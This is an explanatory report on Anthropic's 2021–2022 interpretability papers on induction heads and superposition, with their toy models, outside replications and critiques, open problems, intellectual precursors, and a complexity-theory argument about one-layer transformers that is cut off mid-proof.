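# Toy models of superposition and induction heads: what outside researchers made of two Anthropic findings

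## What did Anthropic publish on induction heads and superposition in 2021 and 2022?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, down to the individual numbers inside them, called weights. A training procedure automatically adjusts these weights over many examples to reduce the network's errors, but this leaves no explanation of how the finished network works. Researchers try to work that out afterwards, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

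Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, published three papers on induction heads and superposition between December 2021 and September 2022. An induction head is a component of a language model that continues repeated patterns. Superposition occurs when a network represents more properties of its input in a layer than the layer has dimensions. Mathematicians, physicists, neuroscientists and independent researchers later studied both as problems in their own right. In both cases, Anthropic's researchers began with a network small enough to analyse almost completely, then asked how much of what they found would apply to large ones.

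### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

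For each position in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers, hundreds long in small models and tens of thousands long in large ones. Elhage and colleagues call this list the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, which represents the token at that position. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, computes something, and adds the result back. The final stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and every layer's output. Researchers can expand this sum into separate paths from input token to output logit and study them one at a time. Much of the 2021 analysis depends on this decomposition.

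Transformer layers come in two kinds. MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") process each position on its own, through a large bank of neurons. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. At every position a head uses three weight matrices to compute three short lists from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. These weights say how strongly the current position "attends" to each of the others. The head then adds up the values in those proportions, passes the total through a fourth matrix, and adds the output to the current residual stream. In symbols:

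h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x

Here A holds the attention weights and mixes positions, while W_O W_V, the product of the output and value matrices, acts on each position separately. So the query and key matrices determine where a head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it moves.

The 2021 paper covers only transformers with at most two layers and leaves out MLP layers. The researchers called that omission a major weakness. MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the team had made little progress on them.

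### How two heads make an induction head

A transformer with no layers can only predict the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One attention layer adds what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns of the form A … B C, in which an earlier token A makes C more likely after B. They could read these directly from the weights. In one such model, ten of the twelve heads mostly copied, raising the probability of an earlier token appearing again where it was plausible. As a side effect of the skip-trigram format, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because one matrix links "keep" with "in" and "at", another links "keep" with "mind" and "bay", and neither links all three words.

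In a two-layer model, an attention head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first through its query, key or value. The paper calls these Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves. In the two-layer model examined, the composition that mattered was K-composition with a first-layer head that attends to the previous token, and together the two heads carry out a small algorithm.

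Take the sequence "red fox saw red". A good guess at the next token is "fox", because "fox" followed "red" last time.

| Position | Token | Mark from the first-layer head | Match with "red"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none | no |
| 2 | fox | "red came before" | yes |
| 3 | saw | "fox came before" | no |
| 4 | red | "saw came before" | no |

In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and writes that token's identity into the current position's stream. The stream at position 2 then contains both "fox" and the information that "red" came before it. In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from this previous-token information and its query from the current token, "red". The query matches the key at position 2, so the head attends there, and its value and output matrices copy "fox", which raises that token's logit. Without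 the shift by one position, the keys would come from the tokens themselves, so the query would match the earlier "red" and the head would copy "red".

If the current token has not occurred before, an induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and contributes almost nothing. Otherwise it follows the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] for any A and B, including pairs that never met in training. To check this, Elhage and colleagues fed the model a string of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowledge of English could not help, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also checked the weights. If the account is right, the query-key circuit should match each token with itself and the value-output circuit should raise each token's own logit, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. This was true of all the induction heads. Elhage and colleagues had picked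 out these heads for their strong K-composition, but that did not guarantee the result, because the strength of composition does not determine its sign.

One diagram in the paper later turned out to be wrong because of a software bug. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens, so real induction heads can be more elaborate than the minimal two-step circuit.

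### The claim about in-context learning

Three months later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) made a far larger claim about these heads. It concerned in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions from material in its prompt, without any change in its weights. Many people use the term for few-shot learning, where a model picks up a task from a handful of examples. The paper used a broader measure, the drop in a model's loss (its prediction error) from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. A bigger drop means the model gains more from context.

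They also needed a new definition of the induction head, because nobody could yet read such circuits off the weights of a model with MLP layers. So they defined it by behaviour. Shown a random sequence that repeats, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Their hypothesis was that in large models the same heads run a looser version of the rule, [A*][B*] … [A] → [B], where A* only resembles A and B* only resembles B, and that this accounts for most in-context learning. They called the evidence "preliminary and indirect". It came from 34 transformers of up to 13 billion parameters and more than 50,000 ablations, experiments that delete a head and measure the damage. They arranged it in six arguments:

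1. Induction heads form early in training, in the same short window in which in-context learning jumps.
2. A change of architecture that makes induction heads easier to form shifts the jump to match.
3. Deleting the induction heads from small models at test time removes much of their in-context learning.
4. Some heads in a large model that copy random sequences also translate, or match abstract patterns.
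5. In small models the known mechanism must help in-context learning, and it could naturally extend to more abstract matching.
6. The measurements look alike from the smallest models to the largest, so the mechanism is probably the same.

Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, in-context learning jumps from under 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4 and stays there. The loss curve shows a visible bump at the same point. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model gets better at finishing "Dursleys", which has appeared before, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had so far always preceded "Dursley". One would expect both changes from induction heads. One-layer models, which lack the second layer the circuit needs, show neither the heads nor the jump.

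Co-occurrence of this kind could have a common cause, and the second argument addresses that worry by intervening. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each head could blend the key at position j with the key just before it:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

σ(α) is a learned value between 0 and 1. This "smeared key" replaces the previous-token head, so one layer should be enough for induction. One-layer models with smeared keys made the jump, and two-layer models with smeared keys made it sooner than they had without them.

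The ablations are the strongest evidence, and the authors said so. In small attention-only models almost all in-context learning disappeared with the induction heads. For their full-scale models they had no ablations. Their own grading of the evidence reflects the gap:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
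| Induction heads do most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

Three heads from a 40-layer model illustrate the fourth argument. The first copies text literally. The second, given a sentence in English, French and German, attends to the earlier-language equivalent of the word that comes next. The third handles lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. All three also pass the random-copying test. These examples show that an induction head can do more than copy, but three hand-picked heads don't establish how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from heads like them.

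Olsson and colleagues themselves raised the most serious rival explanation, that the jump may be the point at which a model first learns to combine heads across layers at all. Induction heads would then appear together with many other two-layer circuits, and in a large model those circuits might contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. The full-scale models also had only about 15 snapshots each across training, which makes the coincidence in timing weaker evidence. The measure is also puzzling. After the jump, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model score nearly the same, because the large model gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens of the text. Later researchers tested the claim on large models directly.

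### A toy model of superposition

The unexplained MLP layers led to the other finding, superposition. Interpretability would be easy if each neuron responded to one recognisable thing. Some neurons in image models do, and researchers call them monosemantic. Most neurons in language models seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The residual stream poses a similar problem. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues pointed out that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1, yet all of them pass information through it.

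In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that neural networks use superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a picture or the name of a particular celebrity. The paper starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers the layer produces), and the feature's strength as length along that direction. In m dimensions, only m directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with m. A network can use these directions to represent the extra features. Because the directions overlap, one active feature makes others look slightly active too, an effect called interference. If features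 are sparse, meaning inactive on most inputs, they are rarely active together and interference stays low.

To find out whether a trained network would do this, they needed to know the true features, so they made them up. An input x is a list of n features. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n features into m hidden numbers and tries to restore them:

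h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has one column per feature, Wᵢ, which is that feature's direction in the hidden space. The same matrix, transposed, does the reading out. The bias b is a constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight Iᵢ for the importance of each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss of that linear network behaves like

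Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. The best a linear network can do is to keep the m most important features at right angles and drop the rest, whatever the sparsity. The ReLU changes the second sum. If only feature i is active, at full strength, the interference it causes becomes

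Σ_{j≠i} Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

so any overlap that comes out negative costs nothing, and a slightly negative bias can cancel small positive overlaps too. The rarer the features, the more the inputs with a single active feature dominate the loss.

The trained networks had two hidden dimensions to represent five features of differing importance. When the data was dense, they represented only the two most important features, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, they stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

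### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, which can be worked out by hand, has two equally important features and a single hidden number. Each feature is active with probability p (1 − S in the paper's notation), and its value when active is uniform on [0,1].

Suppose the features share the dimension by pointing in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], with no bias. The hidden number is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are correct, because the ReLU sets the negative value to zero. If both are active, the network outputs their difference for the larger and zero for the smaller, so each output is too low by the smaller value. The smaller of two uniform numbers has a mean square of 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², so sharing the dimension gives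 a mean squared error of p²/3, summed over the two outputs.

Suppose the network keeps one feature, W = [1, 0], and always outputs the mean of the other, p/2. It reproduces the first feature exactly, so its expected squared error is the variance of the second. That variance is the mean square, p/3, minus the square of the mean, or p/3 − p²/4.

Sharing gives a lower loss when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, that is, when p < 4/7. At p = 0.05, its loss is about one-nineteenth of the loss from keeping only one feature. At p = 1, when both features are always on, its loss is four times as high. Tom McGrath of DeepMind noted in an invited comment that the two features can also point the same way. With equal importance, that gives exactly the same loss as keeping one, so the comparison still holds. A trained network can also adjust its biases and the lengths of its directions, so it may not switch at exactly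 4/7.

The lower of the two losses is continuous at the crossover, but its slope drops from 8/21 to 1/21 as p rises past 4/7, and the weights jump from [1, −1] to [1, 0]. Elhage and colleagues call this a "phase change", by which they mean a discontinuous change, without the physicist's requirement of an infinitely large system. They mapped it for this two-feature network by training ten networks at each combination of sparsity and the second feature's relative importance, which ranged from a tenth to ten times that of the first. The map shows three regions with mostly sharp borders, in which the network ignores the second feature, represents both features in superposition, or gives the second feature the dimension to itself. A map drawn from the calculated losses looks much the same.

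### Polygons, jumps and computation

With many identical features the solutions become oddly regular. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, and asked what share of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. One might expect the shares to shrink smoothly as the features become sparser. Instead they cluster at a few fractions, and each fraction belongs to a shape: 3/4 to the tetrahedron, 2/3 to the triangle, 1/2 to the opposite pair, 2/5 to the pentagon and 3/8 to the square antiprism, a cube with one face given a twist. Several of these also solve the Thomson problem, an old puzzle about how electrons spread out on a sphere when they repel one another. The resemblance has a reason. If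 every stored feature has length one and the biases are zero, minimising interference *is* a problem of spreading points on a sphere, though with a different law of repulsion. In the larger hidden space the network combines small shapes at right angles to each other, so that features in one shape do not interfere with those in another.

"Toy Models of Superposition" tested features that differ from one another, as real features do. As one of five features arranged in a pentagon became rarer, the pentagon deformed smoothly until that feature was about 2.5 times as rare as the others. The model then dropped the rare feature and abruptly rearranged the other four into two opposite pairs. Features that tend to occur together end up at right angles when there is room, and features that never occur together end up opposite one another.

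"Toy Models of Superposition" also briefly examines training. In one network, all the features end up in opposite pairs, with each feature taking up 1/2 of a dimension. Their shares reach that value by jumping between plateaus rather than drifting gradually, and the loss drops when the jumps happen. The paper compares these jumps to the sudden formation of induction heads.

In a further experiment, the network had to compute the absolute value of each feature rather than just store features and read them back. It had 100 features and 40 hidden neurons. An exact solution takes two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features. On dense data, every neuron served a single feature. As the data became sparser, polysemantic neurons appeared, at first for the least important features, until all the neurons were polysemantic and the network approximated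 the function for more features than it had neurons. This is computation in superposition, and it prompted the conjecture that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones.

### What might not carry over

Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition would probably generalise, along with the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons and perhaps a link to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network fail. In the toy model, vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition set in. The researchers called the geometry and the learning dynamics "much more uncertain".

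The polygons depend on features that are independent, equally important and equally sparse, which real features almost certainly are not. "Toy Models of Superposition" describes some of the structure as "too elegant to be true" and probably in part a quirk of the set-up. Gradient descent, the standard training method, often got stuck in the wrong shape when there were only two hidden dimensions, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. For one set of small networks with hidden neurons, they trained a thousand copies of each and showed the best. The diagrams therefore show what the best solutions look like, and a large model trained once may not reach its best solution. The evidence on learning dynamics is even weaker, because it comes from a few phenomena in a few runs, in what the researchers described as a detour.

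"Toy Models of Superposition" argues that real networks use superposition because the idea is consistent with known facts. In the image model InceptionV1, for example, later layers contain more polysemantic neurons and detect rarer things, which fits the toy model's prediction that polysemanticity grows with sparsity. Other explanations could also fit that trend. A direct check would require the true list of features in a real network, but no such list exists, and the toy model has one only because the experimenters wrote it themselves.

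## How did outside researchers take the papers up, and what would make a follow-on productive?

Anthropic published the three papers on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, and organised outside scrutiny itself. Before releasing "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues discussed preliminary results with researchers at other organisations, then invited several of them to comment and printed the comments below the paper, with replies. The commenters were interested colleagues rather than journal referees, and none disputed a main finding. But those who replicated the experiments for the original release wrote their own code from an early draft, without using the notebook that Anthropic published.

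### Comments and replications

Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the basic results, the fractional dimensions and the jumps during training "with very little fuss". Spencer Becker-Kahn of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, got consistent plots from very small models. Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student in Tübingen, later repeated the basic results and the experiments with hidden neurons. These replications show that the toy model's behaviour is not caused by a peculiarity of Anthropic's code, but replications of this kind cannot show whether language models behave similarly.

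Kshitij Sachan, an intern at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replicated the map of phases and found that it looks quite different with other activation functions, so the borders on Anthropic's map depend partly on the use of ReLU. Redwood later published a paper on how a network divides its capacity among features.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact expected loss for two features in one dimension, leaving out the biases. To handle the ReLU, McGrath integrated only over the inputs that make its argument positive. On the resulting loss surface, the best weights sometimes change smoothly with sparsity, which explains a blurry patch on Anthropic's map where the three regions meet. For some settings the surface has two minima, and training may reach the worse one more easily. McGrath suggested that larger networks move between such minima, which would account for the jumps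 during training, but this extrapolates from two features to hundreds.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher and former astrophysicist, worked on removing superposition with Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Nicholas Schiefer, one of the Anthropic authors. They gave a modified toy model enough neurons to avoid polysemanticity, and found a way to initialise and train it that produced monosemantic neurons. They wrote that, "at least in some limits", this may not reduce performance. Elhage and colleagues had expected a large loss of performance, but they were considering a network with a fixed number of neurons, while Jermyn's group allowed extra ones.

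Fred Zhang, a PhD student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, explained a pattern that Anthropic had only observed. When features pack efficiently, their shares of a dimension, Dᵢ, add up to roughly the number of hidden dimensions. Zhang compared Dᵢ with the leverage score, a quantity from numerical linear algebra that measures the largest contribution one vector makes in any direction x:

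τᵢ = max_x (Wᵢ·x)² / Σⱼ (Wⱼ·x)²

Leverage scores always add up to the rank of the matrix, which here is normally the number of hidden dimensions. If the features spread out evenly, the denominator is the same in every direction, so the best x is the direction of Wᵢ and τᵢ equals Dᵢ. In the pentagon, each of the five features has a share of 2/5, and these add up to exactly two dimensions.

In a comment on the induction-head paper of March 2022, Adam Scherlis, also of Redwood, reported finding induction heads in two-layer attention-only models and tested how well the simple description fits them. Scherlis replaced each head's attention scores with an idealised pattern and compared the effect on the loss with that of deleting the head. For the previous-token head, the ideal pattern recovered 99% of the difference in loss. For the induction head, attending only to exact earlier matches and to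 the first token recovered about 65%. Adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

Neel Nanda, who had worked on both induction-head papers at Anthropic before leaving, described a test of the linear representation hypothesis. Martin Wattenberg and colleagues had trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could recover the board position from the model's activations, but only with a nonlinear probe (a small network trained for that purpose). This looked like evidence against the hypothesis. Chris Olah of Anthropic argued that the model might still use linear features, but different ones. Nanda then found that the model linearly represents whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white. A linear probe can recover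 this information, and when Nanda edited the activations along the probe's directions, the model predicted legal moves for the edited board.

This is good evidence because the prediction went against the results available at the time and could have failed. But after a failed probe, anyone can defend the hypothesis by proposing a different set of features, so a success supports the hypothesis more than a failure weakens it.

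### Fourteen open questions

Elhage and colleagues also ended their paper with fourteen open questions. They fall into five subjects.

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Mathematics of the toy model | Do any models of superposition have closed-form solutions? How many features should one expect in superposition? Do the phase changes have a connection to those in compressed sensing? What changes when features are not independent? |
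| Real networks | Is there a statistical test for superposition? How realistic are the toy models? Can one estimate the importance and sparsity of real features? Does superposition go away with enough scale? |
| Definitions | What is the most principled definition of superposition? If only some neurons are interpretable, how much of the model does one understand? |
| Control and side effects | Can one control whether superposition occurs? How does it relate to non-robust features, the useful but fragile cues behind some adversarial examples? |
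| Computation and format | What kinds of computation can networks do on features in superposition? Can they make effective use of nonlinear representations? |

Elhage and colleagues thought the question of control mattered most in practice. The mathematical questions were the easiest for outsiders to start on, since they need no language model and often no more than a laptop. But because they can be studied without a language model, the answers may not apply to language models.

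### Problem lists, teaching and people

Nanda wrote a much longer list for newcomers. *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts that began in December 2022, grades problems from A to D. A beginner might finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks, while a D problem is an ambitious idea that still needs planning. Readers could put their names beside a problem in a shared spreadsheet and use TransformerLens, Nanda's software library for inspecting the insides of GPT-style models.

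The first twenty problems in *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition* concern toy models, and many involve changing one setting. For example, Nanda suggested giving active features a value of exactly 1, or replacing the ReLU with a smoother function. Later problems concern real language models. One is to check whether GPT-2 gives information about a token's position its own dimensions, as the toy model predicts for important features. Another is to work out how an induction head stores which of 50,000 tokens it has seen in a value vector of only 64 numbers.

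Nanda called toy models "completely useless if we aren't learning anything about real models", and had seen several toy projects fail because they missed a key part of the problem. Nanda's own first attempt put a ReLU on the hidden layer, but the network learned a large positive bias that kept the ReLU always on, so the ReLU had no effect.

The list also separates two meanings of "superposition". In the residual stream, a network compresses features it already has and recovers them later. In an MLP layer, it must compute more new features than the layer has neurons. Nanda considered the second more important and much harder to understand, but the main toy model represents the first.

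For induction heads, *200 COP in MI Analysing Training Dynamics* pointed readers to public models with saved snapshots. Stanford had released ten GPT-2 models, differing in random seed and size, with 600 snapshots each. The Pythia models from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had 143 each, compared with about 15 for Anthropic's full-scale models. Outsiders could therefore examine how induction heads form in finer detail than the original study had, and Nanda suggested trying to predict before training which heads would combine. In July 2024 Nanda marked the series as out of date, partly because it left out sparse autoencoders. Lee Sharkey and colleagues had already tried these on toy data in a comment on Anthropic's paper.

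Anthropic also published exercises, and the 2021 paper came with a set of videos. *Transformer Circuits*, a post on the Alignment Forum, recommended the videos as an introduction to the work. Nanda recorded a three-hour commentary, *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which included opinions on which parts replicate. As the findings spread, some accounts became less cautious. Course notes from the Bau Lab describe induction heads as appearing in a sharp transition at around two billion tokens, and treat this as a sign that training finds the circuit reliably. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* presented the toy model to general readers.

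Anthropic and outside researchers were never fully separate groups. Wattenberg worked at Harvard while co-writing the toy-model paper. Jermyn and Hubinger later joined Anthropic. Nanda left Anthropic, and The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* introduces Nanda as a researcher at Google DeepMind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a newer list by about 30 researchers from 18 organisations, gives Wu's affiliation as Anthropic and Sharkey's as Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation.

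### How much was the lab's own?

Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition "isn't a novel idea". In the first version of their paper, they traced the idea to polysemantic neurons. After hearing from readers, they updated the paper to cite work by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues as the earliest reference they knew. Arora's group had suggested that the vector for a word with several meanings, such as "bank", is a superposition of vectors for the separate meanings.

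Cognitive scientists had a close relative of the toy model's arithmetic decades earlier. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed storing a structure, such as a sentence, as a sum of products between fillers (the words) and roles (their places in the sentence). With fillers fᵢ and roles rᵢ of length one, the stored object is

M = Σᵢ fᵢ rᵢᵀ

Multiplying M by rⱼ retrieves fⱼ plus an error, Σ_{i≠j} fᵢ (rᵢ·rⱼ). Like interference in the toy model, the error disappears if the roles are at right angles and grows as they overlap. *Developing a Foundation of Vector Symbolic Architectures Using Category Theory* (Shaw, Furlong and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of related methods that also came out of cognitive science. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) developed a theory of how many symbols a recurrent network can superpose in one vector and still retrieve. A reader of the 2025 post *Alternative Models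 of Superposition* was still pointing out the connection. In these schemes a person usually chooses the vectors, often at random, while the toy model learns its own.

Compressed sensing is the mathematical study of when a long list of numbers can be recovered from a few measurements. If at most k of n entries are non-zero, recovery in various settings requires the number of measurements, m, to be at least on the order of k log(n/k). Elhage and colleagues used such a result to limit how many features the toy model can represent, with its dimensions as the measurements. When each feature is active with probability p, k is about pn, so for a given p the number of features can grow only in proportion to m. The limit on features per dimension rises quickly as features become rarer, by about 22-fold if p falls from 5% to 0.1%. The toy model may fall well short of this limit, because compressed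 sensing allows much more powerful decoding than a single layer with a ReLU.

Neuroscientists have long debated how groups of neurons represent information. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) used an example from a 1989 paper by Simon Thorpe, with four shapes in four colours. A network can represent these with sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape; with eight, four for the shapes and four for the colours; or with four, by numbering the sixteen objects in binary. Olah called the eight-neuron code composition and the four-neuron code superposition. The two compete, because a network can pack many items into a few neurons only if those items rarely occur together. Olah did not claim to have discovered this.

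Mixed selectivity, another idea from neuroscience, resembles superposition but serves a different purpose. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported in 2013 that many neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex respond to combinations of task variables. They argued that this increases the number of dimensions in the neural activity, so that a simple readout can compute more functions. Superposition instead fits many features into fewer dimensions. A neuron that responds to several things is therefore compatible with either account.

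Induction has a precursor in associative recall. In 2014 Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind showed a network a list of items, then one of those items again, and trained it to produce the next item on the list. Anthropic, by contrast, found a mechanism for nearly the same task in models trained only to predict text.

A separate theory of in-context learning grew up at about the same time. In 2022 Shivam Garg and colleagues trained transformers on prompts made of example inputs and outputs, and found that they could predict new values of a linear function about as well as the standard least-squares method. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues then offered a mechanism. Start with weights of zero and take one step of gradient descent on examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). With step size η, the prediction for a new input x is

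η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

An attention head without the usual normalisation can compute exactly this, with x as the query, the xᵢ as keys and the yᵢ as values. An induction head also matches a query against keys, but it copies a token, whereas this head fits a line. Garg and von Oswald measured errors on artificial regression problems, while Anthropic measured how loss falls over the course of a text, so a result about one kind of in-context learning may not hold for the other.

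Most of the underlying ideas were therefore old. Anthropic's contribution was to show that ordinary training produces superposition in a network whose true features are known, to map when this happens, and to find induction circuits in the weights of language models.

### Four tests for a follow-on

Four questions, written for this report, can help separate later research that produced new knowledge from research that mainly varied Anthropic's examples.

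1. Does a line of work answer a question the papers left open?
2. Does it make a prediction that could fail on models that nobody built for the purpose?
3. Does it correct or limit a claim of the lab?
4. Do people outside the line use it?

McGrath's calculation does well on the first and third tests, though only for two features. The Othello result passes the second. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads* may also pass the second, because it relates the formation of these heads to how often and how reliably pairs of tokens repeat in the training text. Anyone can measure both in a new text, train a model on it and see whether the prediction fails. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report growing calls for claims of this kind, which others can reproduce and refute.

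An elaboration changes the toy model's settings and draws conclusions only about the toy model. Roe and Goldstein spent roughly 30 hours on one, *Alternative Models of Superposition*, after a mentorship programme in 2025, and said they weren't confident in the findings. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* is an explainer written as groundwork for another, about whether features that never matter at the same time are more likely to share dimensions. Such projects are a reasonable way to learn the subject, and some achieve more than that. Sachan, for example, only changed the activation function, but the result limited what Anthropic could claim about its map.

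The first test is weak because it lets Anthropic set the agenda, and the fourth because it partly measures what is fashionable. It is also hard to say who counts as an outsider when commenters become Anthropic employees.

Theorems need separate treatment, because a theorem can be important to complexity theory, the study of what resources a computation requires, without explaining much about trained networks. A proof that some setting of the weights solves a task doesn't show that training will find that setting. Lower bounds on the size of network needed for a task do apply to trained networks, provided they fit the proof's assumptions, but these bounds often leave out the constants. For instance, the compressed-sensing limit gives the rate at which the maximum number of features rises as features become rarer, but not how many fit into a layer with 4,096 dimensions.

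## Why does the induction task need two layers of attention?

Anthropic's one-layer models never formed induction heads, as expected given that the circuit uses two layers. But training might have missed weights that can perform the task in one layer. Complexity theorists studied this as a question of expressivity, which is what a network of a given size can compute with the best possible weights, whether or not training finds them.

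They first needed an exact task. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, start from a sequence of n tokens, σ₁ … σₙ, drawn from a finite alphabet. At every position i the network must output

τᵢ = σ_{j+1}, where j is the last position before i with σⱼ = σᵢ

or the symbol ⊥ ("nothing") if the token has not occurred before. For "red fox saw red" the correct outputs are ⊥, ⊥, ⊥ and "fox".

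The definition used by Sanford and colleagues counts only the latest match. Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, pointed out that induction heads in language models attend to all the earlier matches. They defined the output as an average over the tokens that followed similar tokens, weighted by similarity. The same two-layer circuit handles both definitions, though their outputs can differ. If "red" was followed by "fox" twice and by "hen" once, the average gives "fox" two thirds of the weight, while the version of Sanford and colleagues gives whichever came last.

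The task soon became a standard exercise. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, includes induction heads as a worked example. In *Performance–Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) take the need for two layers as established and ask how to divide a layer's dimensions among its heads.

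### A two-layer solution

Alberto Bietti and colleagues gave an explicit solution to the induction task in 2023, using two layers with one attention head in each. Wang and colleagues later showed that each head needs to do very little.

The first-layer head can ignore what the tokens are. It subtracts c from a token's attention score for every step further back than the previous token. The tokens before the previous one then get weights of e^(−c), e^(−2c) and so on, relative to its weight. These add up to very little however long the text is, so the head copies the previous token with an error of at most a constant times e^(−c).

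The second-layer head, which does the matching and copying, can ignore position if all the matches count. To select only the latest match, it can add a small bonus to the scores of later positions, a trick that Yang and colleagues list among their recipes.

Sanford and colleagues measure the size of such a network by multiplying the number of heads h, the embedding dimension m (the length of the list of numbers at each position) and the bits of precision p in each number. If the alphabet has no more than n tokens, two layers can solve the task with h and m constant and p proportional to log n. The logarithm appears because telling n things apart takes about log n bits, so ten bits are enough for a thousand things and twenty for a million.

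### Why one layer has to be large

The intuition, from *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), is that in the sequence A B … A, the token B and the second A share no information at the start, so a first-layer head at the second A has no information it can use to find B. A single layer might still solve the task less directly, for example by gathering most of the context into one position for the MLP to search, but Sanford and colleagues proved that any such method requires a very large model.

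Their proof comes from communication complexity, which studies how many bits people must exchange to compute something when each has only part of the input. In a problem called INDEX, Alice has a string of k bits, f₁ … f_k, and Bob has a number i* between 1 and k. Bob wants to know the bit at position i*. Alice doesn't know i* and may send him only one message, which must contain at least k bits if Bob is always to get the right answer. With fewer bits, two different strings would lead to the same message, and Bob would be wrong for one of them whenever i* was a position where they differ.

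An induction task can contain this problem. Alice and Bob fill in alternate positions of a sequence of length n = 2k + 1:

e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?

Bob controls the e's, and sets e_{i*} to "?" and the rest to 0. If Alice's bits are 0, 1, 1, 0 and Bob's number is 3, the sequence is

0 0 0 1 ? 1 0 0 ?

The last token, "?", occurred once before, at e₃, and the next token was f₃, which is 1. So a network that solves the induction task also finds Bob's bit.

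Now suppose that a one-layer transformer solves it. At the last position, each attention head outputs

(A + B) / (Z_A + Z_B)

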